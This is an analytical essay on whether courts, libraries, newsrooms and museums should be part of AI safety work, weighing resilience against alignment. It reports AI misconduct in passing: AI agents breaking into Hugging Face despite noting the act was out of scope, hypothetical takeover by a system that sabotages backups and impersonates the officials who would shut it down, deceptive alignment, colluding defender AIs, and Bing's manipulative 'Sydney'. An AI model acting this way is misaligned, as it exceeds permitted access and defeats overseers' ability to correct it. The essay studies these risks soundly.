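# Should public-interest and cultural institutions be part of the AI safety agenda?

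## What would it mean to put institutions and culture on the AI safety agenda?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its concerns range from faulty software and criminal misuse to outcomes from which humanity could never recover. The AI safety agenda is the set of problems that the field's funders, researchers and government bodies treat as theirs to solve. Alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what they should) has long been central to that agenda, and work on compute (the chips and data centres behind advanced AI) has since been added. Some researchers, foundations and civil-society groups also want to include courts, newsrooms, libraries, museums and public trust in them. Their proposals differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests, so whether they are right depends heavily on the specific proposal.

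### Basic terms

Alignment is technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers and users intend. A standard method is to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers they prefer. Failures are called misalignment, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. In 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and the evaluation organisation METR classed the episode as a misalignment incident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent as writing that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent went on anyway, on the grounds that its task was impossible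 and its peers were doing the same. Alignment in this sense does not settle whether the developer's or the user's goals are good.

Compute is the hardware, software and infrastructure that developers need to build and run AI systems. Compute work means building, securing, tracking, limiting or sharing out the chips and data centres for advanced AI. For example, the British government gives its AI Security Institute, a research body that tests leading models, priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

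Societal resilience is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Measures that Bengio and colleagues list suggest how a hospital could do this in an AI-assisted cyberattack without changing the AI model that the attacker used. The hospital could resist the attack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, and absorb it by cutting off the infected part of its network while backup systems keep the wards running. It could recover by restoring its records from offline copies, without paying a ransom, and adapt by reporting the incident so that other hospitals can close the same gap.

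Public-interest institutions exist to serve the public rather than owners. They include courts, regulators, universities, a free press, public broadcasters and civil-society groups. A court serves the public in this way when it orders a company to hand over its internal safety tests. Cultural institutions, such as museums, archives, arts organisations and religious bodies, keep, make and pass on culture. A town archive that preserves a century of local newspapers is an example. A public library belongs to both groups. The difference matters because a court or regulator, unlike a museum, can compel an AI company to act. A museum can contribute to safety only through what people know, value and trust, so a good argument for including regulators does not necessarily apply to museums.

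Trust is warranted when it depends on whether a person, institution or system is reliable. A patient's trust in a diagnostic program is warranted if it rests on independent tests, but not if it rests on how fluently the program writes. A campaign that raises trust in AI, or in a newspaper, without making that trust better warranted could therefore do harm.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Among these risks, the field has focused most on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes. Longtermism is the view that the far-future effects of what people do now are the most important feature of those actions, or at least among the most important. Suppose a donor can either rebuild a city's flood defences or pay for research that has a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. A longtermist may prefer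 the research, even if the flood defences would certainly save lives, because they count everyone who might live over the coming millennia among its beneficiaries.

### How alignment and compute came first

Großmann traces the worry behind alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, before the field existed, that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, by the AI safety researcher Casper, points to a more recent source, the fear that a rogue system with unintended goals would cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out that fear at length in a 2014 book. Casper also gives two sociological explanations for the focus on alignment. He argues that people with technical training have dominated the field and naturally turn to well-posed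 technical problems, and that AI companies benefit from a story in which the public should fear the machines rather than their owners. The second explanation rests on who benefits, which is weak evidence of what anyone intended.

A reader who works on technical alignment disputed Casper's picture of the field, replying that hardly anyone prominent in technical alignment believes it is enough on its own. The reader noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which long did technical alignment research, had moved to governance, and guessed that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was steering people towards governance and outreach about as often as towards technical work. The reply is a useful correction, since even a field centred on alignment may employ many people on other things.

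Compute joined the AI safety agenda for different reasons. Developers have made AI systems more capable in large part by using more compute, and they have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Bengio and colleagues describe this investment as a bet that computing power will remain important. Chips are also physical goods, so officials can count them and stop them at a border. In October 2022, the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China.

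In 2023, as Britain was preparing the first international AI safety summit, *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a technology together with the people and organisations around it. Official research agendas have since widened. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes a section on societal resilience, and its research questions include how institutions and norms can adapt once AI systems act as autonomous entities. The AI Security Institute now lists societal resilience beside alignment among its research areas, and its Societal Resilience team develops measures for regulators, researchers and communities of users as well as for AI companies. However, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) describes the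 topic as underexplored, in a literature that still concentrates on what models can do and on the companies that build the most advanced ones.

On 1 June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, published *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had left frontier research that March to run the Foundation's resilience work. Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team believed that ensuring AI benefits society "depended primarily on solving the ...". He says alignment "remains critical", but the Foundation now regards it as "only one part of the puzzle". He argues that society will also need independent research, public infrastructure, coordination across the industry and new fields of expertise. Zaremba, who told the journalist Alex Heath that "There is no way to align fire", compares AI to fire and electricity, which became tolerable through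 hydrants, fire departments, insulated wires, testing bodies and building codes.

The statement shows how one influential organisation describes its thinking, but it is poor evidence that the new thinking is correct. OpenAI has an interest in how the public divides responsibility for AI between those who build it and those who must live with it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, observed that the word "resilience" presents the advance of AI as inevitable and as something for society to withstand. The comparison with fire is also limited, because fire does not look for gaps in a building code, whereas an AI system with aims of its own might. Zaremba does keep the safety of the models themselves among the programme's first four areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

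That list does not include culture. The Foundation supports arts organisations and local newsrooms through a separate community fund. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the fund's grants as helping these organisations explore what AI can do for their work, which is a different purpose from protecting people against AI. Zaremba's essay thus includes more than alignment on the agenda, but leaves open whether cultural institutions such as theatres and libraries belong there.

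### Three claims that people run together

Supporters of institutions tend to move between three claims of very different strength:

(a) Institutions are useful tools for safety.

(b) Institutions are a distinct kind of protection, which alignment and compute work cannot supply.

(c) Institutions matter as much as alignment and compute for the long-run outcome.

(a) is easily mistaken for (c), but the example of a public library shows how far apart they are. In May 2026 the research institute Data & Society (2026) launched AI Civics, a programme to give the American public more of a voice in how companies and governments design and deploy AI. Its first partner is the Digital Public Library of America, and the opening phase will bring communities together in libraries across the country, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The Digital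 Public Library also wants to help people use and judge AI tools, as a 2026 notice by Japan's National Diet Library reports.

A library might, for example, run evening classes on phone scams that use cloned voices. To support (a), the library's defenders would have to show that people who attend get better at recognising fakes, that they keep the skill as the fakes improve, and that they lose less money as a result. High attendance would not show this. Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* describes the series on AI that it held with the New York Public Library in 2025 as widely attended, which is evidence only of demand. A better test would be to offer the class in a randomly chosen half of a city's branches and compare fraud losses a year later. The defenders would also want to know what else the money could buy. If banks could prevent more fraud for less money by delaying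 suspicious transfers, the class would be a poor choice for reducing fraud, even though it was useful.

Claim (b) requires a harm that remains even when every AI system does what its developers and users intend and all the chips are secure. Großmann notes that many institutions rely on the effort of writing to them to limit what they receive, and that AI can make it so easy to produce hundreds of comments or applications that they swamp an office expecting a human volume of post. Each assistant may be doing what its user asked, and much of the fix is to change how the office takes in and weighs submissions. The library's corresponding contribution might be its collection of books, newspapers and public records, which no AI company controls and which readers can use to check what an assistant has told them. The library's defenders would have to show that readers, or journalists on their behalf,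 do check, and that errors get corrected as a result. They would also have to show that no technical measure, such as an assistant that cites its sources properly or a digital signature on genuine documents, could do the same job. Because claim (b) uses the words "cannot supply", one adequate technical substitute would refute it for that use of the library.

Under (c), the library's defenders would need to show that healthy libraries have a lasting effect on the world's path, and that this effect is comparable in size to the difference between aligned and misaligned advanced AI. No trial across library branches could establish that. The evidence would have to come from history and theory, so it would be uncertain.

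"As much as" is also ambiguous. If losing either sound institutions or alignment would ruin the future, then in one sense they matter equally. But a funder with a million dollars to give needs to know what the next million will achieve, which depends on how likely each is to fail without help and on its neglectedness, meaning how few resources it already gets. Someone can therefore believe that libraries are indispensable and that an AI safety fund should give them nothing.

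One of Großmann's main theses is that alignment is not sufficient. An argument for this thesis supports (b) only in part. It implies that something else is necessary, but it would take a further argument to show that libraries, or any other particular kind of institution, are what is missing.

### Importance and the agenda

Much that is important to society, such as clean water, does not belong on the AI safety agenda. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and said they meant to complement other assessments, including the work of a United Nations panel. Narrowing the scope did not imply that privacy no longer mattered. The agenda also includes measures few people have heard of, such as the screening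 that stops laboratories from supplying dangerous DNA sequences.

Two conditions seem reasonable for putting an institution on the AI safety agenda. The institution should affect how dangerous AI is or how much damage it does, and people who work on AI safety should be able to add something that culture ministries, city councils and arts foundations would not provide anyway. The first condition is harder to apply to what philanthropists call broad interventions, which strengthen a society's general capacities, than to targeted ones, which aim at a single risk. A library's story hour for small children is valuable but only remotely connected with AI, whereas its class on avoiding fraud has a direct connection. Since some of what a library does might qualify and most of it need not, it may be a mistake to ask whether libraries as a whole belong on the agenda.

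Claim (a) has the widest support, at least for institutions in general. The AI Security Institute and the Singapore Consensus treat resilience as part of safety research. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an additional layer of defence, but warn that there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI. Their examples include media literacy programmes and public education but no libraries or arts bodies. Großmann and Casper hold something close to (b). So does the AI researcher David Krueger, who argues in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that developers lack the incentive to pay for enough safety because it is expensive and benefits everyone, and that alignment alone does not solve this.

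Plain statements of (c) are rarer. Casper comes nearest when he says that the field's core priorities should be government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparedness, but he does not list culture. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI do include it, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* names the arts alongside labour, democracy, education and security. But their stated aim is that people should have a stake in the future of AI, which is not a claim about the very long run. Many longtermists reject (c) and put alignment first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Großmann quotes it, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Another of Casper's readers doubts that today's institutional problems will last long enough to deserve such weight, because systems much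 smarter than people would probably transform the institutions within a few decades.

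## How could a resilient society limit harm that safer models do not prevent?

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't protect anyone from models without that training. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for resilience on this gap. It calls for more "adaptation", meaning efforts to reduce the expected harm from AI capabilities that already exist, however widely they have spread. It compares this with climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares people for the warming that happens anyway.

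Bernardi and colleagues worry mainly that AI capabilities keep getting cheaper. According to estimates they cite, the computing for GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. If costs keep falling, a government that relied only on supervising developers would end up supervising small firms and perhaps private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable. Safeguards inside a model can also fail. Anyone who can download a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, may be able to train the safeguards away cheaply. Safeguards that hold also limit legitimate use, since a model that will not discuss virology is as unhelpful to a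 medical student as to a terrorist.

This argument applies best to capabilities that have existed for some time. Bernardi and colleagues accept that rules for whichever developers are in the lead may remain workable, but they think society would need to adapt as well.

### From a capability to lasting damage

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five stages. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Alignment work and restrictions on access affect the first two stages, and adaptation addresses the other three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact.

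Election manipulation is their fullest example. In a hypothetical case, a company develops software that can copy a voice from a short sample, and within a year anyone can download something similar. A week before a close election for mayor, a campaign worker uses it to fake a recording of the rival candidate accepting a bribe, and posts the recording from hundreds of invented accounts. Avoidance has to work before the recording is posted. A criminal penalty for election interference might have deterred the campaign worker, and a platform that asked new users to prove they were human would have made the accounts harder to create.

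Once the recording is out, the initial harm is the false beliefs that voters form from it, so a fake that nobody believes has done no harm yet. As defences, Bernardi and colleagues suggest public awareness campaigns that teach voters to question such recordings, and provenance records that show when a recording was captured and how it has been edited since. Detection software could also help the platform label or remove the fake.

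The impact comes when the wrong candidate wins, or when voters lose faith in elections. Bernardi and colleagues propose impartial, open investigations as a remedy and, in extreme cases, a new vote. They cite reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia as precedents, but advise caution. It is much easier to show that a recording is fake than to show that it changed the result, and a losing party could demand a new vote after every fake.

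Measures at one stage can also make another stage worse. Bernardi and colleagues mention the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty politician gains when people believe any recording might be fake. A campaign that only teaches voters to distrust what they hear could increase this dividend. Provenance records carry less of that risk because they help honest sources be believed.

One round of such measures would not be enough, because the software and the people who misuse it both change. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe a cycle of assessing the risk, finding and comparing possible responses, putting the best into practice and measuring the result. After the mayoral election, the electoral authority might first collect reports of faked recordings and ask AI companies how people use their voice tools. It might then test two warning messages on random samples of voters. At the next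 election, it could send out the better one, check whether fewer people believed the fakes, and use what it learned to start the next round. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep this cycle going. Bengio and colleagues use a broader definition, in which adapting is only one part of resilience.

But elections for mayor may be four years apart, while voice software can improve in months. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers, and that AI's part in a harm is often harder to trace than tobacco's. Some damage might become permanent before society had completed the cycle once. They therefore recommend that developers release their most advanced systems in stages, to give everyone else time to prepare. This means adaptation depends partly on restraint by the developers whose failures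 it is supposed to cover.

Adaptation overlaps with work on the models in another way too. One of the defences that Bernardi and colleagues list against losing control to AI decision-makers is heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, which is alignment. Their framework helps people think of measures, but they make no claim about how likely their three threats are or how well the listed measures would work, so others have to test the measures.

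### What is known about the measures

Bengio and colleagues reviewed that evidence for their 2026 report and concluded that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested". They sort examples into a table by four kinds of risk and four functions (resist, absorb, recover, adapt). To help prevent a biological attack, for instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. If an attack happens anyway, early detection and contact tracing can contain the outbreak, stockpiled vaccines can help society recover, and governments can strengthen international biosecurity rules afterwards. The entries for synthetic media include media literacy, software that detects and labels fakes, correction notices, and legal liability for anyone who spreads undisclosed fakes.

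Some measures are considerably more developed than others. Organisations have had years to practise responding to cyberattacks, whereas software for detecting AI-generated content is still at an early stage. The examples in the table also draw on precedents that did not involve AI. How much this matters probably depends on the measure. Quarantine works on a virus whether or not AI helped to create it, so experience with natural outbreaks is good evidence. Experience with teaching people to spot clumsy photo editing is much weaker evidence of how they will cope with a flawless synthetic voice. In general, older evidence should apply best to measures that deal with the consequences of an attack, because those consequences may be much the same with or without AI.

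A measure that works on its own can still fail to limit harm if another measure is missing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after the storm, but flights remained late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, training a town's residents to report faked recordings might achieve little if nobody at the electoral office reads the reports.

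AI can strengthen defences as well as attacks. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws, reportedly helped to stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. But attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Funding defensive AI therefore does not necessarily make society more resilient.

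### Preparing for different kinds of AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that experts will agree on what kind of AI is coming, so a government that waits for agreement because there is so little evidence could wait indefinitely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people will keep control of AI and that institutions will adopt it gradually, as they did earlier technologies. Others expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a defence against one of these futures may make the other worse.

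Their main example is nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people and countries can obtain powerful AI. It includes licences for developers, bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and export controls on chips, which are also part of compute work. A government worried about superintelligence may want only a few closely watched companies to have powerful AI, but concentrating power in those companies adds to the danger that people will use AI to exploit or dominate others.

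Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because they think much of it would help in either case. They include policies to protect the foundations of democracy, such as the free press and fair labour markets, and policies to build knowledge, such as AI literacy and technical expertise in government. They also include direct precautions such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. A final group of policies promotes competition, open models and a variety of regulators. They admit that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously. Although they count all of these policies as resilience, a reader who fears AI takeover could accept all but the final group.

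In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to AI gains a few months at most, because open-weight models are only that far behind the best closed ones. They would rather use the time to strengthen defences, and they draw on the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and have become standard tools for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition was rough, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

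They also suggest why governments have done so little. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local bodies to cooperate over years, which the American federal government does badly, whereas the president can restrict a handful of companies by decree. This explanation is plausible, but it counts against their proposal as well as for it, because if ordinary policymaking is as weak as they say, the defences may not be ready when the few months are over.

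People can support resilience without seeing AI as a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, calls that view "deeply wrong" but accepts that its policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes good defences even more urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have been clearer about the value of resilience against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. One diffuse harm is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit without any attack.

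### Resilience as a national advantage

Bengio and colleagues note that the benefits of resilience spread so widely that each company or agency tends to invest too little. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that governments have a selfish reason to invest more, because a country that copes well with AI accidents could gain an advantage in all five races of the "pentathlon" between countries. The races are to build the most advanced AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the world market, to gain military power from it, and to avoid a collapse of safety standards that ends in disaster.

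The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable, however good the safety devices, when the parts of a system are tightly connected and interact in ways nobody foresaw. Jackson expects the same of AI agents that act at high speed inside power grids, supply chains and banks. On this view, a country's gain from AI is the benefit minus the cost of accidents, added up over many years. He gives the example of a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5% lower accident costs. In his two middle scenarios, where costs are close to benefits, the latecomer eventually overtakes the leader.

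Jackson's argument depends mostly on the costs of AI being close to its benefits, as some invented figures show. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the leader 95 and the latecomer 90.25. The leader gains 5 a year and the latecomer 9.75, so the latecomer makes up a five-year head start in a little over five years. But if accidents cost the leader only 10 and the latecomer 9.5, catching up would take 900 years. Jackson says that resilience matters less to a country's competitive position when costs are small. He doesn't consider who within a country bears the costs, so his argument could support a policy that protects national income while a few towns suffer most of the accidents.

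A national interest in resilience also does not guarantee that anyone inside the nation will pay for it. Jackson recalls that in the years after the attacks of September 2001, scholars feared companies would underinvest in protection because a careless neighbour could still bring them down. He expects a similar weakest-link problem with AI, and suggests that companies work together on it or that regional or national leaders intervene.

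### What an extra layer is worth

If resilience is an extra layer of defence, its value depends on the layers that are already there. An invented example shows how the sum works. Suppose three things stand between a forger and a successful deception of the voters. The AI model fails to refuse the forger's request in 20% of cases, the platform fails to catch the fake in 30%, and voters fail to see through it in 50%. If these failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one layer makes the others neither more nor less likely to fail, the probability that the deception succeeds is

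0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

Now suppose a media literacy campaign lowers the voters' failure rate to 40%. The probability of a successful deception falls to 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, a reduction of one fifth, even though voters remain the weakest layer.

Real failures are often not independent. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a single cause defeats all the layers together. It might be a new open-weight model that refuses nothing and produces voices that neither software nor people can tell from real ones. The probability of a successful deception is now

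0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0494 without the campaign, and

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.024 = 0.0435 with it.

The same campaign now cuts the total by only about 12%, although it still prevents about 59 deceptions out of 10,000 attempts, compared with 60 when there was no common cause. The percentage is lower because 200 of the remaining deceptions would succeed however well the voters learned the lesson. Halving the chance of the common cause would prevent about 97 deceptions, more than the campaign does.

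Safeguards may fail together more often as society relies on fewer AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI disasters might unfold, warn of this risk for institutions that share the same models or infrastructure. If the platform's detector and the voter's personal assistant run on the same model, a fake that fools one will probably fool the other. A reporter can phone the candidate and visit the place where the bribe supposedly changed hands. This check is slower, but a flaw in the model would not disable it.

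### An opponent that defeats every layer

The most serious objection to resilience is that a superintelligent system seeking power for itself could deliberately make all the layers fail together. It could look for the weak point in each layer and choose when to attack. It might corrupt a hospital's backups long before attacking the hospital, or impersonate the officials responsible for shutting it down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book Jackson cites for the extreme scenarios he sets aside, are well known for arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. If such a system had a 90% chance of defeating all the layers in the example at once, the media literacy campaign would prevent 6 successes out of 9,030. Resilience would be almost useless against the outcome that many AI safety researchers fear most.

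The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds a timetable to this objection, predicting that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop and that the resulting systems will invalidate any argument that relies on what AI cannot do. It also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people could control such systems without aligning them.

One reply is that society could obstruct some of the many steps a takeover would need. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts human extinction has to explain how an initial failure spreads, why nobody manages to intervene, and why the survivors cannot recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at lesser tasks. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted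 them quickly, the owner would switch it off and have it redesigned, so it would never reach a position of power.

The robot is a convenient example because it fails openly. Deceptive alignment is a harder case, because the system would behave well and pass every early test until it had enough power to stop behaving well. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and argue that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They may be right, but nobody has tried these methods on a system much more capable than its examiners. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that dangerous behaviour does not always come from a failure to understand instructions.

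The number of steps in a takeover offers less protection than it appears to, because having many obstacles helps a great deal only when the system finds at least some of them difficult. A system that had to overcome five independent obstacles would succeed about 3% of the time if it had a 50% chance at each, but 95% of the time if it had a 99% chance at each.

The other reply is that most of the expected harm from AI may come from problems smaller than a takeover. Jackson has in mind accidents that cost millions or billions of dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about surveillance, inequality and a weakened press, and they call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. This reply gives a good reason to invest in resilience, since these lesser harms are worth preventing even if takeover remains possible. It does not show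 that resilience would stop a takeover, and someone who thinks extinction outweighs everything else could accept it and still fund alignment. However, Jackson suggests that smaller incidents may be steps towards an extreme future, and so a chance to build protections early.

Which side is right about takeover depends largely on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change rests on how slowly organisations adopt new tools, but their 2026 essay acknowledges that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The speed that matters here is how fast AI capabilities grow compared with how fast society can complete its cycle of adaptation. Sienicki and Sienicki write this comparison as a gap,

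G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to monitor, limit and interrupt them at time t. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin. With a decade of visible warning incidents, society might go through the cycle several times. With a jump over a few months, it might not complete it once.

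The other deciding assumption is that the defenders have trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable as the hostile system. If they do, ordinary obstacles such as bank controls and physical inspections could delay that system while they respond. If their AI shares the hostile system's hidden aims, it would work with that system instead. Against systems far more capable than people, resilience therefore probably depends on someone having solved alignment well enough to build reliable defenders, so it would be unwise to fund resilience as a substitute for alignment work. The case for resilience is much stronger against human criminals, accidents and less capable AI systems, where it does not depend on alignment in this way.

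### Where cultural institutions come in

Very little of this resilience work involves libraries, museums or arts organisations. Only two of the sixteen entries in the table by Bengio and colleagues, those that include media literacy and public education, give libraries or museums an obvious role. Newspapers might help with a third, the notices that correct synthetic content. But a museum cannot screen DNA orders, patch a hospital's software or stockpile vaccines, and a theatre could do little more against an engineered virus than close when health authorities asked it to.

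AI literacy is one of nine recommendations by Bernardi and colleagues, who assign it to educators, governments and journalists. Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect the free press, which makes sense however AI develops, so people with no interest in AI may pay for it without help from an AI safety fund.

The case for including cultural institutions in the AI safety agenda is therefore strongest where the harm is false belief, as with the faked recording. Even there, the case depends on whether media literacy changes what people believe and do, which has to be judged from the evidence on trust and crises. A local archive might also help a reporter check a recording when every detector has failed, because it has its own copies of old speeches and council minutes.

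Jackson comes closest to giving public-interest and cultural institutions a role of their own. He suggests that people check important AI advice with others they trust, and mentions schools and religious organisations as places to do so. The protection this offers depends on whether the trust is warranted. For example, a woman who asks her priest about a chatbot's advice on her heart medication is safer if he sends her to a pharmacist, but may be in more danger if he gives his own opinion.

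## Could people lose control even if AI systems do as they are told?

Backups, stockpiled vaccines and warnings about faked recordings protect people against attacks and breakdowns. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without either. Companies, governments and households replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and each AI system does what its owner asks. Eventually people have too little influence over the economy, the state and culture to win it back. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably, because humanity would have lost the power to choose its own future. They think it could also lead to extinction.

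### Why institutions have served people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions working in their interest partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. People also have influence because institutions cannot run without their work, money and consent. A government that starves its soldiers will soon have no army, whether or not it holds elections. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

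In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to supply what workers want. People might still live well on dividends or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, companies run by AI would outbid people for land and energy until people could barely afford necessities.

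Wages may not fall steadily as AI takes over more tasks. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A few years of rising pay would therefore not disprove their forecast, which makes it harder to test early.

States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and so have less need to satisfy their citizens. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could then take away revolt as the citizens' last resort. The oil comparison is the closest this part of the argument comes to historical evidence, but it does not show that the outcome is inevitable.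 Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it had firm democratic institutions before it found oil.

People could lose control without anyone wanting it. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a country that keeps human officers in charge of its defences may fear a faster rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition to push out those that keep people in these roles.

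### Culture when machines make and choose it

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They borrow from the theory of cultural evolution, in which ideas and customs spread when people copy them and die out when people stop. Some, such as a good recipe or a fair way to settle disputes, spread because they help people, while others spread because they exploit fear, vanity or loneliness.

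Until now, both kinds have needed people to carry them. Communities with useful customs tended to do well, and others copied them. Harmful customs could last for centuries, but there was a limit to the harm, because a sect that told its members to stop eating would soon die out. People have also steered culture on purpose, through teaching, criticism and decisions about what to publish, which is much of what schools, newspapers and museums do.

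A parent remembers a lullaby that a grandmother sang, and sings it again because it puts the baby to sleep. Now suppose an app writes thousands of lullabies, sings them through a speaker in the nursery, and keeps the ones after which families use the app most. The parents still press the button, but the songs that keep them using the app may not be the ones that get the baby to sleep. The AI system did not disobey anyone, because the company wanted families to use the app more and they did.

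Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could replace people in every part of culture, including as the audience. The printing press and the camera also changed which works spread, but people still had to write the books and take the pictures. Writers already adjust their work to suit the algorithms that recommend it. If AI systems did much of the reading, they might favour works that other AI systems can easily understand and pass on.

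Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Users could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model with a few lines of text. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. It is weaker evidence that culture can function without people, because people found Sydney fascinating and spread the story. AI companies also noticed the pattern and now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

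Speed is a separate danger. Society took decades to learn how to live with spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. Kulveit and colleagues call such learned defences cultural "antibodies", and fear that AI will produce new hazards faster than people can adapt. A propagandist could have an AI system generate thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory, watch which ones people share, and improve those overnight. Even if people still chose what to share, they would be choosing among messages the propagandist had tuned to their weaknesses.

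People may welcome much of the change. An AI companion is always available and offers patience and affection that many people cannot easily get from others. Once enough friends and colleagues rely on AI to find and discuss things, someone who refuses to use it may be left out, much as it is hard to go to court without a lawyer.

The amount of art people make would be a poor guide to how much influence they have kept. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can now use modern tools to produce more elaborate work and reach a wider public, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could likewise be lively but have little effect on anything else. At the extreme, an ideology that harmed people could outlast the communities it ruined, because AI systems would keep spreading it.

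Unlike the economic argument, the theory has to deal with the fact that culture shapes what people want. A generation that grew up with AI companions might sincerely prefer them. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but argue that we can still ask whether a cultural pattern is good for people. That seems right for clear harms such as ill health. It is less clear for changes in taste, because someone who dislikes AI-made music could too easily call its popularity disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture is also mainly a forecast rather than a summary of what researchers have measured so far.

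### How the three weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, the state and public culture can influence one another for the worse, even though the state might also restrain companies and a healthy public culture might restrain the state. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and use the resulting freedom to earn more money and gain more influence.

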